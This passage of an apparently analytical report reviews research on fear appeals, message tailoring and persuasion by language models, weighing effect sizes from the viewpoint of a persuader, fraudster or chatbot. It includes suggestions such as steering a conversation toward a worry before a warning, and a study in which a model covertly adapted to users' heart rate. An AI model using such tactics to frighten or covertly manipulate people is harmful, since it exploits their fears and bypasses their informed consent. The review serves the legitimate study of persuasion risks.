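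Fear appeals had strongly negative effects in some samples. In a 1966 experiment by Leventhal and Watts, the effect on behaviour was −1.57 among 52 smokers and almost exactly zero among nonsmokers. In a 1999 experiment by Keller, a message about condoms had an effect of −0.68 on people who did not use them and 0.66 on people who already did. Priolo and Milhabet found an effect of −0.55 among smokers committed to smoking and 0.49 among smokers who weren't. In these three experiments, the messages backfired among people with a habit to defend. There are exceptions, and with groups this small it is easy to see a pattern that isn't there.

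Some positive effects were also extreme, the largest in the set being 3.01. In a single experiment by Das and colleagues, the effects in four groups of 37 to 52 people ranged from −1.09 to 2.12. Such numbers should not be taken at face value as evidence for or against backfire.

Because the average effect of fear appeals is positive, someone sending the same warning to a million people can accept that it will backfire with some of them. If backfires are predictable, a system that tailors its warnings could do better by learning which people react this way and leaving fear out of its messages to them.

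### The dispute over efficacy

Like researchers, the organisations that design campaigns disagree about fear appeals. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, whereas the Drug Free Action Alliance believes they don't work.

A group of psychologists in the Netherlands has questioned the effectiveness of fear appeals for years. *Reactions to threatening health messages* (2012) points out that messages stressing the severity of a danger are popular, but often have no effect on behaviour or a counterproductive one. It suggests that people keep using them because they are intuitively appealing and because defensive reactions are hard to foresee.

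In *Threatening communication* (2013), Peters, Ruiter and Kok applied a stricter standard, accepting only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. These experiments compare high and low threat at both high and low efficacy, which shows whether the effect of threat depends on efficacy. Six studies qualified, and in these, threat had an effect only when efficacy was high. Peters and colleagues advised campaigners to use threats only where pilot tests show that efficacy rises. Bigsby and Albarracín report that the overall effect on behaviour from this work was d = 0.11, which was not statistically significant.

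Later papers from the group state the conclusion more strongly. *Sixty years of fear appeal research* (Ruiter and colleagues, 2014) reviewed six meta-analyses and concluded that information about coping matters more than threat. Kok, Peters and colleagues (2017) wrote that fear appeals change behaviour only under specific, rare circumstances, and that people who doubt they can cope react defensively. According to Malouff's summary in *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?*, the group argues that no convincing experiment shows that fear appeals work without high self-efficacy, and that smokers, the usual audience, have little confidence that they can quit.

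The 154 samples whose messages contained no efficacy statement still had an average effect of 0.21, with an interval well above zero. This is the main evidence against the claim that fear needs efficacy to work at all, because the average should be near zero if that claim were true.

However, the two sides are partly discussing different things. Tannenbaum and colleagues recorded whether a message mentioned efficacy, whereas the critics' theory concerns what readers believe. People usually know they can visit a clinic without a leaflet telling them, so many readers of messages without efficacy statements probably had high efficacy already. The average effect of 0.21 for such messages therefore does not show that fear works on people who feel helpless.

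Better evidence on this point comes from nine experiments in the meta-analysis with separate results for low and high efficacy, which can be compared directly. In all nine, the fear appeal did better when efficacy was high. The simple average is −0.01 for low efficacy and 0.82 for high efficacy, or 0.09 and 0.96 when weighted by sample size. Among the experiments on smokers, the largest, by Wong and Cappella, found −0.01 with low efficacy and 0.81 with high efficacy.

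These figures support the critics' main point that fear does little for people who don't believe in the remedy. They give less support to the idea that fear backfires. Seven of the ten low-efficacy results were negative, but none was clearly below zero by itself. In a 1966 experiment by Chu, however, fear changed behaviour even in the low-efficacy sample of 240 people (0.36), though much less than with high efficacy (1.71). Most of the nine studies measured attitudes or intentions, so there is little evidence on behaviour.

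Witte and Allen had similarly found in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* that strong fear combined with high efficacy produced the most behaviour change, and that fear appeals also provoke defensive avoidance and reactance. The same campaign can have both effects because its readers differ in how confident they are.

A 2014 meta-analysis by Sheeran and colleagues covered attempts to heighten people's sense of risk, including many that were not fear appeals. Bigsby and Albarracín report two of its comparisons. Interventions that raised only response efficacy did better than those that didn't, by d = 0.38. Interventions that raised both response efficacy and self-efficacy did better than those that raised neither, by d = 0.98. These differences are large, but they come from eight and seven studies respectively, and the interventions that raised people's confidence may also have been better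 in other ways.

### Which kind of efficacy matters

Bigsby and Albarracín tried to separate the two kinds of efficacy in a more recent meta-analysis that looked only at intentions and behaviour. They searched for experiments up to September 2019 and included 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. For each message, they recorded whether it supported, cast doubt on or ignored each of the two efficacy beliefs.

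Fear appeals had a stronger effect when they assured people that the action works. Assuring people that they could carry it out made no detectable difference. Casting doubt on the action didn't matter either, although Bigsby and Albarracín had expected doubt to be more harmful than silence.

This conflicts with *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, which singles out self-efficacy as especially important. The two findings could both be right if self-efficacy matters but a sentence in a leaflet rarely changes it. People can accept a stranger's word that a vaccine prevents tetanus, but they have much better evidence than the stranger about whether they can give up smoking, because they may have tried several times. If so, an interactive system might raise self-efficacy more than a leaflet does, because it can ask what went wrong last time and help with that obstacle. None of these meta-analyses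 tests this.

Making people feel more threatened may not change what they intend to do. In the more recent *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?*, researchers randomly assigned women from the community to read articles about COVID-19 that differed in threat and in efficacy. They expected the threatening article to strengthen intentions to follow the protective measures, especially when paired with reassurance about efficacy. The threatening article made people feel more threatened but did not strengthen their intentions. Most readers had probably been hearing frightening things about the virus for months by then, so one more article had little to add.

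In a 1974 experiment by Smart and Fejer, frightening messages about marijuana had slightly negative effects on intentions, among both users and nonusers. But a frightening message about a fictitious drug had an effect of 1.66, because people had no experience or prior opinion to set against it. If this holds more widely, it helps fraudsters, who can invent a danger that the victim has never heard of.

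### What the experiments leave out

Nearly all these experiments tested messages that recommended something good for the reader, like a vaccination or a seat belt. It isn't obvious whether fear appeals would work better or worse for someone asking for money on false pretences. A victim who believes the story thinks that paying is in their interest, so the warning may work on them much as a health warning would, but a suspicious victim has an excellent reason to refuse that readers of health advice don't have.

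The credibility of the source probably matters too, which may be why scammers pose as banks. Tannenbaum and colleagues could not test this across their whole set of experiments, because most used something like a public service announcement and described the source only vaguely. In a 1975 experiment by Fukada on syphilis tests, a credible source raised the effect from −0.19 to 0.58 when efficacy was low and from 0.31 to 0.89 when it was high.

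People might also resist more if they knew that someone was trying to frighten them into something. Another of Fukada's experiments, from 1983, tested this by telling some participants in advance that the message was meant to persuade them. The effect averaged 0.72 across the four groups he warned and 0.93 across the four he didn't, so the warning may have weakened the message slightly, but the message still worked. Participants might have minded the persuasion more if the recommendation hadn't been for their own benefit.

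Of the 244 samples with a recorded delay, 194 had their results measured on the same day as the fear appeal. This is a serious weakness for predicting the effect of anti-smoking campaigns, because an intention formed in a laboratory may fade within days. It matters less for predicting the success of a fraudster who wants a payment within the hour.

Participants in an experiment also tend to read what the researcher gives them, so they have little opportunity for the avoidance that the theories predict. Experiments may therefore make fear appeals look more effective than they are.

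Finally, the evidence on repeated exposure is very limited, although a chatbot could return to the same worry every day. The 2015 meta-analysis includes three experiments that compared one exposure with several:

| Experiment | Outcome | One exposure | Repeated exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz (1969) | Attitudes | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Kirscht and Haefner (1973) | Behaviour | 0.22 | 0.06 after two, −0.10 after three |
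| Skilbeck and colleagues (1977) | Following a diet | −0.99 | −1.23 |

The effect fell with repetition in all three experiments, as one would expect if people get used to a warning or become annoyed by it. But the samples had between 27 and 60 people, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The experiments also repeated material prepared in advance, whereas a chatbot could change the subject when a warning stopped working, or wait a week and try again.

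## Experiments that fit a message to the person, before language models

The average effect of d = 0.29 for fear appeals comes from experiments in which worried and unworried people read the same message. Psychologists, advertisers and health researchers also tried to measure how much more a message persuades when it fits its reader. Many of their experiments did not use fear, so much of their evidence on tailored fear appeals is indirect.

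### Anxious and calm readers

A persuader could tailor a message to how anxious the reader is. Researchers have mostly measured trait anxiety, a lasting tendency to be anxious. In *Fear Appeal in Traffic Safety Advertising*, Janssens and De Pelsmacker (2007) distinguish this trait from a temporary state of anxiety. Someone who is usually calm can still be anxious about a particular debt.

Three small experiments can be used to compare how anxious and calm people respond to frightening messages. In 1954 Janis and Feshbach followed up their work on tooth decay by separating anxious students from calm ones. Goldstein (1959), who also used messages about dental hygiene, divided high-school students with a sentence-completion test into "copers" and "avoiders", whom Boster and Mongeau treat as calm and anxious respectively. Wheatley and Oshikawa (1970) gave college students a mild or a frightening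 message about life insurance. The figures for Goldstein are converted from correlations that Boster and Mongeau report, and those for the other two experiments come from Tannenbaum and colleagues. A negative number means the more frightening message did worse than the comparison.

| Experiment | Effect on calm readers (d) | Effect on anxious readers (d) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janis and Feshbach (1954) | −0.14 | −0.68 | 0.54 |
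| Goldstein (1959) | −0.02 | −0.52 | 0.50 |
| Wheatley and Oshikawa (1970) | 0.30 | −0.14 | 0.44 |

None of the three experiments is convincing on its own. Tannenbaum and colleagues list 49 calm and 47 anxious people for Wheatley and Oshikawa. Boster and Mongeau's figures imply 77 in each group, but even then neither group's effect is clearly different from zero. The differences between calm and anxious people are very similar across the three experiments, though. If the variance of each effect is roughly 4 divided by the number of people, the weighted average difference is 0.50, with a 95% interval of about 0.08 to 0.91. So fear appeals probably do work less well on anxious people, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

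That average could be too low or too high. Boster and Mongeau think crude measurement made the effect look smaller than it is. But Goldstein compared only the top and bottom quarters of his sample, and Wheatley and Oshikawa only the top and bottom thirds. Leaving out the people in the middle exaggerates the difference between ordinary anxious and calm people. Researchers who found no difference may also have been less likely to report results by anxiety.

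Even a real difference of 0.50 would help a persuader only a little. Suppose half the audience is anxious, half is calm, and Wheatley and Oshikawa's figures are exactly right. Compared with sending everyone the mild message, sending everyone the frightening one would gain an average of (0.30 − 0.14)/2 = 0.08, and sending the frightening one only to calm people would gain 0.30/2 = 0.15. Knowing who is anxious therefore adds 0.07. On the figures from the other two experiments it adds nothing, because the mild message was the better choice for both groups.

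Later studies don't settle the matter. Janssens and De Pelsmacker showed 197 Belgian students a mock newspaper containing an advertisement against speeding. The milder version had a photograph of an injured person in a crashed car, and the stronger one had a blood-covered face in intensive care. The surrounding articles carried either good or bad news. Their main finding about anxiety was that calm students disapproved of speeding more when the stronger advertisement appeared among bad news. They had expected the news to matter only for anxious students. Carruthers, Krisjanous and colleagues found that a strong threat appeal for a counselling service was not effective with high-anxiety students, whereas positive feelings about the advertisement helped. That fits the older pattern, but they describe the study as exploratory.

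Researchers also disagree about who counts as anxious. Hill and Gardner (1980) compared "repressors", who tend to avoid thinking about threats, with "sensitizers", who tend to dwell on them. The fear appeal had an effect of −0.59 on 27 repressors and 0.44 on 25 sensitizers. Boster and Mongeau liken repressors to anxious people, which makes the result fit the pattern. But it seems at least as natural to call sensitizers the anxious ones, which would make the result contradict the pattern.

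### Other differences between readers

The meta-analyses give little basis for tailoring fear appeals to other traits. Tannenbaum and colleagues did not test whether the effect of fear appeals varied with trait anxiety, and they found no reliable difference between people from individualist and collectivist cultures, or between people who had and had not already begun to change their behaviour. Results for self-esteem conflict. Ramirez and Lasater found that more fear improved toothbrushing only among people with low self-esteem, while Leventhal and Trembly reported that it increased compliance only among people with high self-esteem.

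Relevance to the reader, which tailoring is supposed to provide, has no consistent effect either. In Janssens and De Pelsmacker's experiment, the stronger photograph had almost no effect on the attitudes of drivers (0.01) or non-drivers (−0.04). In Liberman and Chaiken's 1992 experiment on the dangers of coffee, the effect was 0.35 whether the message had high or low relevance for the women reading it. Beck and Davis (1978) found an effect of 1.03 among people with high interest in the subject and −0.05 among people with low interest, but each group had only 31 people.

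Boster and Mongeau found a larger difference between people who volunteered for an experiment and people who didn't. Across 20 studies, the correlation between how frightening a message was and how much attitudes changed was 0.32 for volunteers and 0.07 for non-volunteers, or d of about 0.68 and 0.14. People who receive scam calls haven't volunteered for them, so experiments could exaggerate the effect of fear appeals on unwilling audiences. In the few studies of behaviour, however, effects tended to be larger for people who had not volunteered.

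### Advertisements matched to personality

Advertisers have tried to fit messages to personality, usually described by the "Big Five" traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and other negative emotions, is the trait most closely related to fear. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Marketing Is More Effective When Targeted to Personality Profiles*, Jacob Hirsh, Sonia Kang and Galen Bodenhausen recruited 324 people in 2012 and wrote five advertisements for one mobile phone, each aimed at a different trait. People rated an advertisement more highly when it suited their personality.

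This design provides little evidence about compliance, because people can like an advertisement for a phone without buying one. An advertisement for neurotic people also doesn't have to frighten them, since it can promise safety instead. Some later researchers left neuroticism out of their experiments because such reassurance may appeal to calm people too.

Three field experiments measured what people did. They reached more than 3.5 million people with advertisements that either matched or did not match their extraversion or openness, as inferred from their digital footprints. Matched advertisements brought up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones. When few people buy, 50% more purchases is an odds ratio of about 1.5, so d is ln(1.5)/1.814, or about 0.22. If one person in ten thousand would buy the product without matching, a 50% increase adds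 one sale for every twenty thousand people.

Dean Eckles and colleagues objected in 2018 that these were not true experiments. Facebook's system shows each advertisement to the users it predicts will respond, so people who saw matched advertisements may have differed from people who saw mismatched ones in ways unrelated to the match. The researchers replied that this was very unlikely to explain their results. They may be right, but without random assignment it is safer to treat 0.22 as an upper limit than as an estimate.

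Zarouali and colleagues avoided this problem in two experiments on political advertisements. They used an algorithm to estimate participants' extraversion from texts they had written, then showed them an advertisement that either suited that trait or didn't. Matching advertisements persuaded people more, including in the second experiment, where the advertisements were emotionally charged. But the comparison was with mismatched advertisements, so part of the difference may come from a poor fit making an advertisement less persuasive.

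### Messages matched to motives

The largest body of evidence concerns motivational matching, which means fitting a message to a person's goals, values or needs. For example, an appeal for volunteers might stress useful contacts to someone who wants a better job, and benefits to society to someone who wants to help others. *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) combined 702 experiments with 206,482 participants. Matched messages did better than the comparison messages by an average of r = 0.20 (equivalent to d = 0.40).

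For this report's purpose, most of those comparisons overstate the benefit of matching. The advantage over generic messages was r = 0.17, or d of about 0.35. It was about the same (r = 0.15 to 0.17) when researchers fitted the message to the individual instead of the situation. The main averages by outcome were d = 0.43 for attitudes, 0.39 for intentions, 0.36 for observed behaviour and 0.15 for self-reported behaviour.

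Matching changed observed behaviour more than self-reported behaviour, which is surprising because people can exaggerate what they say they did. The most likely explanation is that the two figures come from different kinds of studies. Matching had less effect on health choices than on consumer choices, and less after a delay than immediately. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues note that many of their smaller estimates come from trials on smoking, a very hard habit to change.

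The average effect of matching a message to a person's motives was r = 0.17 when researchers measured the motive directly and 0.14 when they inferred it from something else, such as membership of a group. The difference was not statistically significant, but the studies differed in many other ways, and the few that compared both methods directly tended to favour measurement. The averages are therefore only weak evidence that an AI system could guess people's motives almost as well as it could ask about them.

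The effect was larger (0.22) when experimenters first brought a motive to mind and then showed people a message that matched it. They might ask people to think about their duties before showing them an advertisement about avoiding losses. A chatbot could do something similar by steering the conversation towards a worry before giving the warning, so it would depend less on finding a worry the person already had.

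Results varied widely. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues expect 95% of effects to fall between r = −0.38 and r = 0.66. If true effects follow a normal curve, about a quarter of matched messages would do worse than the message they replaced, which is about the same share as in the earlier rough calculation for fear appeals. A persuader therefore cannot assume that matching has worked in a particular case without testing it.

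### The cost of a wrong guess

Part of the apparent benefit of matching messages to people comes from the harm done by mismatched messages. Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, distinguished messages that conflict with a person's motives from messages unrelated to them. In their first experiment, 689 Americans answered questions about why they might volunteer and then read one of seven descriptions of a volunteer organisation. The more a description conflicted with their motives, the less it persuaded them. In the second, with 1,101 people, appeals to the wrong political values reduced persuasion more than appeals to the right ones increased it.

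The averages from the 2022 meta-analysis give a rough idea of how accurate a system's guesses would have to be. Matched messages beat clashing ones by r = 0.30 (d = 0.63), irrelevant ones by r = 0.19 (d = 0.39) and generic ones by r = 0.17 (d = 0.35):

1. A clashing message is therefore about 0.63 − 0.35 = 0.28 worse than a generic one.
2. If every wrong guess produces a clash, tailoring breaks even when the share of correct guesses is 0.28/0.63, or about 45%.
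3. If every wrong guess produces only an irrelevant message, the loss is 0.39 − 0.35 = 0.04, and the share needed is 0.04/0.39, or about 10%.

These averages come from different studies, so the percentages are only illustrative. A wrong guess about a person's fears is probably more likely to make a message irrelevant than to make it clash with the person. A man who doesn't worry about burglary will most likely ignore a warning about it, and has no reason to take offence. If so, a system could guess badly and still do slightly better than a generic message, provided that a generic message about the right subject is hardly better than an irrelevant one. That seems doubtful for fear appeals, which depend on the danger concerning the reader.

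### Computer-tailored health advice

Health researchers have used tailoring more practically than advertisers have. Typically, a person fills in a questionnaire about a habit, and a computer picks paragraphs that suit the answers. A smoker who says she is afraid of gaining weight gets advice about weight, while one who has tried to quit three times gets advice about relapse.

Noar and colleagues (2007) pooled 57 studies of tailored printed materials and found an average effect of r = 0.074 (d of about 0.15). Later meta-analyses by Krebs and colleagues and by Lustria and colleagues covered programmes delivered by computer and over the web. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues put the averages from this line of research at r = 0.06 to 0.10 (d = 0.12 to 0.20). Some studies compared tailored advice with no advice at all, so the benefit of tailoring itself is probably smaller.

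These effects are about half the size of those for motivational matching. One reason may be that researchers mostly tailored messages to demographic facts, beliefs about health, obstacles and past behaviour, while Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues argue that values and goals are more central to people. Another reason is that the health studies often tried to change long-standing habits. In the 2022 meta-analysis, the benefit of motivational matching was also below r = 0.10 among patients and people at risk of a disease.

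It is unclear which group of studies a tailored fear appeal resembles more. Avoiding something one dreads is a motive. But if the message addresses how likely a person thinks a danger is, or what stops them from acting, it resembles messages that health researchers have already tested, which had small effects.

Researchers have also fitted the wording of health messages to the recommended action, stressing losses for tests that might detect an illness and gains for actions that prevent one. The idea is that people see tests as risky and accept more risk when thinking about losses. Matching the wording this way had an average benefit of only r = 0.03 to 0.08, or d = 0.06 to 0.16. Fear appeals also stress losses, which would suggest that they work better for detection than for prevention, but Tannenbaum and colleagues tested for this difference and did not find it.

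### Telling people their own risk

A genetic test can show someone that they are more likely than average to get lung cancer or diabetes. Telling people their results comes close to isolating the effect of perceived susceptibility, because the threat is individual and true. If people ignore general warnings mainly because they think "that won't happen to me", a personal result should change what they do.

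It mostly doesn't. Hollands and colleagues (2016) reviewed 18 studies in which researchers told people about their genetic risk of diseases that they could make less likely by changing their behaviour:

| Behaviour | Effect of genetic risk information | Approximate d (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up smoking | Odds ratio 0.92 (0.63 to 1.35) | −0.05 (−0.25 to 0.17) |
| Diet | d = 0.12 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.24) |
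| Physical activity | d = −0.03 | −0.03 (−0.13 to 0.08) |

They also found no clear evidence that people told they carried a risky gene changed their behavior more than people told they did not. The evidence was generally low quality, and the interval for smoking includes a modest benefit. But a large effect on exercise or diet is very unlikely.

These results weaken the simplest argument for tailored fear appeals, that people will act once they see that a danger applies to them. They fit the view that people also need confidence in a remedy. Smokers already know that smoking is dangerous, and a genetic test result does not make it easier to quit.

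These experiments do not show that a tailored warning from a skilled persuader would fail. A laboratory report is dry, and the extra risk it describes may be small. A persuader can choose the most upsetting truth, or invent one, and immediately follow it with something easy to do. Diet, exercise and smoking are also habits, and changing a habit is harder than taking a single action.

### How much tailoring adds

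The table sets the main estimates side by side.

| Method | Comparison | Added effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic risk information, effect on three health behaviours | No personal genetic information | −0.05 to 0.12 |
| Computer-tailored and printed health advice | Untailored advice or none | 0.12 to 0.20 |
| Personality-matched advertisements, effect on purchases | Mismatched or unpersonalised advertisements | Up to 0.22 |
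| Motivational matching, effect on all outcomes | Generic message | 0.35 |

Non-AI methods of tailoring therefore add between 0 and about 0.35. For lasting changes in behaviour, 0.1 to 0.2 is the most defensible range, because it comes from many trials of real health programmes. The higher figure relies heavily on student samples, on measures of attitudes and intentions, and on measurements taken soon after the message. It is still relevant to fraud, because a fraudster also wants an immediate response to a single message.

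None of these studies tested whether tailoring a message to the individual changes the effect of making it more frightening. Such a test would compare mild and frightening messages, each in a generic and a tailored version. The closest evidence comes from two small experiments that varied whom a frightening message was about.

In 1965 Powell tried to persuade people to support community fallout shelters with messages that described a threat to the listener, their family or the nation. Making the message more frightening had an effect of −0.52 when the threat was to the listener, 0.84 when it was to their family and 0.01 when it was to the nation. Each group had fewer than 30 people. Boster and Mongeau point out that changing the target also changed how frightened people were, so the family version may have worked better only because it was scarier. If the result is real, it could be more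 useful for a persuader to know who someone loves than what they fear for themselves.

Keller and Block (1996) found something similar. Adding fear had an effect of 0.84 on intentions when the message led readers to think about someone else, but −0.01 when it led them to think about themselves. The difference is barely larger than its margin of error. These figures also measure only the gain from adding fear, so we can't tell from them which of the four messages worked best. The personal message may already have been persuasive in its mild form, with little left to gain, or readers may have become defensive when a frightening message was about them.

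Either explanation is a reason not to add the average effect of fear appeals (0.29) to the effect of motivational matching (0.35). The sum of 0.64 would be right only if fear worked equally well in personal and impersonal messages, but in both experiments it worked worse when the threat was to the reader.

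## Experiments on personalisation by language models

In most of the experiments without AI, people described themselves in a questionnaire. A language model often has to infer what someone is like from what they write, then use this to persuade them better than a good general message would. Most researchers have tested only one of these two steps at a time. They usually call tailoring "personalisation", although some fit messages to groups rather than individuals.

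### Inferring traits and worries from text

*Seeing Is Not Knowing* (Ding, Zelazny and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest accuracy figures. Eighty adolescents with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts shared about 2.4 million private Instagram messages and filled in eight questionnaires. Ten language models used extracts from the messages to predict each person's answers.

The models' predictions were most accurate for experiences that leave a written record. The correlation between predicted and actual scores reached 0.38 for how much the adolescents communicated about mental health online, 0.31 for discrimination and 0.27 for bad experiences with peers. For the other five questionnaires, on subjects such as social support, sleep and belonging, the correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.06, so the predictions did not distinguish high scorers from low scorers. When friends sent someone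 comforting messages, the models often predicted that the person felt supported, even when the person had reported otherwise.

Some of these failed predictions looked accurate. For the questionnaire on comparing oneself with others, one method produced predictions that were 83% "close" to the real scores, but the correlation was −0.14. The predictions varied less than half as much as the real scores. A model that predicts a score near the middle for everyone is seldom far wrong, but its predictions are useless to a persuader who wants to treat people differently.

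The models would probably judge fear badly, as they did some other experiences. Severity and susceptibility are beliefs about a danger, and a person's messages may not reveal them. For example, a man's messages may show that he lost his job but not whether he fears poverty or is glad to have left. But a chatbot could ask him, which the models in this study could not do.

None of the eight questionnaires measured anxiety, and the other available figures are for broad personality traits. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites an earlier system that predicted traits from job interviews with an average correlation of 0.37. It also cites much better results from two-hour interviews with 1,052 people, but most people tell a chatbot far less than that in one sitting. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, compared three models' guesses with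 self-reports from 555 people who had talked about recent emotional and social experiences, and concluded that the models' ability was still limited. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) raises the possibility that people enjoy a conversation less when the chatbot asks questions to draw out their personality.

A correlation of 0.38 sounds more useful than it is. Suppose a model uses its predictions to sort people into a higher and a lower half. If the scores follow a normal curve, the share it sorts correctly is:

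1/2 + arcsin(0.38)/π = 0.62

A coin would get 50% right. The earlier averages for motivational matching give a rough idea of what 62% accuracy is worth. A matched message did better than a generic one by d = 0.35, while a clashing message did worse by 0.28 and an irrelevant one by 0.04:

- If every wrong guess produces a clash, the average gain is 0.62 × 0.35 − 0.38 × 0.28 = 0.11.
- If every wrong guess produces an irrelevant message, it is 0.62 × 0.35 − 0.38 × 0.04 = 0.20.

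A persuader who relies on guesses this accurate loses roughly 40% to 70% of the benefit of matching. The loss could be larger for fears, because the model would have to choose among dozens of possible worries rather than between two halves of a scale. It could also be smaller, because the people a model sorts wrongly are mostly near the middle of the scale, where the wrong version probably does the least harm.

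### Reading the body instead

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, gave a model physiological data about the people it was trying to persuade. Twenty-four people each wore a virtual-reality headset and had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they had chosen. The headset recorded their heart rate and pupil size. In two conversations, the model received data on how much these had varied during the person's last turn, and an instruction to infer the person's state and adapt to it without mentioning the signals. In the other two, it received neither the data nor the instruction. Participants learned about the sensing only halfway through the session.

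People moved at least one point towards the model's position on a seven-point scale in 25 of 47 conversations (53%) with sensing on, compared with 12 of 46 (26%) with sensing off. The odds ratio was 3.20, which converts to a d of about 0.64. That is larger than any of the averages for tailoring without AI, but its confidence interval is wide (about 0.22 to 1.06).

The comparison of 53% with 26% includes conversations held after participants had learned about the sensing, so it doesn't measure the effect of covert sensing alone. Wei and colleagues found no reliable difference in opinion change between the two halves of the session, but with 24 people they could easily have missed one. While the sensing was secret, participants rated the model 1.42 points more persuasive when it had the signals, but after they were told, the difference fell to 0.33 points. Since the disclosure always came at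 the midpoint, boredom or practice could account for some of that drop.

A more serious problem is that the model always received the signals together with the instruction to adapt. With sensing on, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% with sensing off. People may have just found a more assertive model more convincing, in which case a persuader could ask for that style without buying the headset. In a preliminary test, judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in almost all replies when the model had both the data and the instruction, but in only 15% when it had the instruction alone. So the data did affect what the model wrote, but the experiment didn't test whether another person's heart rate might have affected it just as much.

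The conditions also used different topics, and the participants came from one university. Wei and colleagues did not test whether the model detected participants' emotions correctly. Even a model that did so would still have to infer what caused them.

### What personal information adds

Two frequently cited results suggest that personal information makes language models considerably more persuasive. In seven experiments by Matz and colleagues (2024), GPT models wrote messages to suit people's personalities. According to *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (Xu, Zhou and Zhao, 2026), these messages were more persuasive than generic ones on consumer, political and health topics, and some made people willing to pay more for a product. The gains were clearest for extraversion and openness. Salvi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 debate people. According to *LLM-Generated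 Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent in about two-thirds of debates when it had demographic facts about the person it was debating.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested political messages that a model had written for particular readers and found little advantage over untargeted ones. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reported a much larger set of experiments, in which 76,977 people in the UK each talked with one of 19 models about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

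The team tried three ways of using personal information:

- They put the person's initial opinion, and the reasons the person had written for it, into the model's instructions.
- They trained models on earlier conversations together with the participants' opinions, reasons and nine demographic and political facts.
- They used the same information to train a second model, which predicted which of several draft replies would persuade the person most.

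Personalisation added an average of 0.43 percentage points (0.22 to 0.64) to the shift in opinion, and no method added more than one point. The average condition moved opinions by 9.4 points, so personalisation accounted for about a twentieth of that. If individual opinions had a standard deviation of 25 points, which is plausible for such a scale, 0.43 points would be an effect size (d) of less than 0.02.

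Two other changes raised persuasion more than personalisation did. Telling the models to use facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to persuade (10.6 points against 8.3). Post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from large amounts of text, raised persuasion by up to 51%. When the team used their own method to train leading commercial models for persuasion, the average gain was only 0.63 points, hardly more than from personalisation. But two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their developer's post-training were 3.5 points apart.

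Some instructions drawn from psychological theory worked worse than simply telling the models to be as persuasive as possible. These included appealing to people's moral values and drawing out their experiences, as canvassers do in long doorstep conversations. Telling the models to use many facts worked best, even though the claims they then made were less often true. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under the others.

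### Why the results conflict

The studies compared personalised messages with different things, gave the models different information and used different formats.

| Work | What the model knew | Comparison | Format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues (2024) | Personality traits | Generic messages | Written messages | Higher ratings, sometimes higher willingness to pay |
| Salvi and colleagues (2025) | Demographic facts | A human opponent | Debate | The model was more persuasive in about two-thirds of debates |
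| Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) | Demographic and political facts | Untargeted messages | Written messages | Little or no gain |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Opinions, reasons and demographic facts | Models without this information | Conversation | 0.43 points |

The choice of comparison explains much of Salvi's result. A personalised GPT-4 may be more persuasive than a human because it has been given the person's age and politics, or because it argues better than most people do. Only a comparison of GPT-4 with and without that information can separate these explanations.

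It does not explain the results of Matz and colleagues, whose comparison messages were also generic. Their results may differ from those of Hackenburg and colleagues because the two teams measured different things. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions before and after the conversation. This is a harder test than asking people to rate how persuasive a message is, because people who rate a message as persuasive don't necessarily change their minds. One of Wei's participants, for example, called the chatbot's points quite valid but kept the same opinion.

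The type of information probably also matters. Knowing that someone is a 40-year-old conservative woman reveals little about what frightens her. Participants in the 2025 experiments had explained in their own words why they held their opinions. That is more useful to a persuader than age or sex, but the models still gained very little from it. No one in these experiments told a model what a person was worried about.

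The conversational format is another possible explanation, because a model that starts with no information can learn the person's opinion and reasons from their first reply. The 0.43 points therefore measure the effect of knowing these things in advance, and adapting during the conversation could have a larger effect. In the same experiments, a conversation changed opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message from the same model. Adaptation may explain part of that difference, although a conversation also takes longer and contains more facts.

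Hackenburg and Margetts found that giving a model information about the reader in advance also had little benefit in single messages, where the model cannot learn about the reader as it goes. Learning during a conversation is therefore probably not the whole explanation for why advance information helps so little.

Only one of these experiments is relevant to anxious people. Meguellati and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to write one-line phone advertisements for people high in openness or in neuroticism, and 400 people each rated one advertisement written by either the model or a human. Among readers of the model's advertisement for neurotic people, purchase intention averaged 3.77 out of 5 for those high in neuroticism and 4.15 for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model's advertisement for open people did better with its intended readers, whose purchase intention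 averaged 4.14, against 3.69 for the rest.

This comparison is between different people reading the same advertisement, so it is weak evidence about matching. People high in neuroticism may be less keen to buy a phone, and open people may be keener, whichever advertisement they read. The human-written advertisements gave the same pattern, which fits this explanation.

### Keeping the recommendation in the message

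Matching a message to a personality trait can fail because the model changes the argument along with the tone. Xu and colleagues first had GPT-4 write pairs of messages for a smartwatch and a flu vaccine, one for people high in a trait and one for people low in it. In most cases, people did not prefer the version written for them. The smartwatch message for people high in openness called the watch a work of art and included little about its practical functions, while the message for people low in openness described health data, calls and payments. Few people buy a smartwatch as art, so the first message was weak even for its intended readers.

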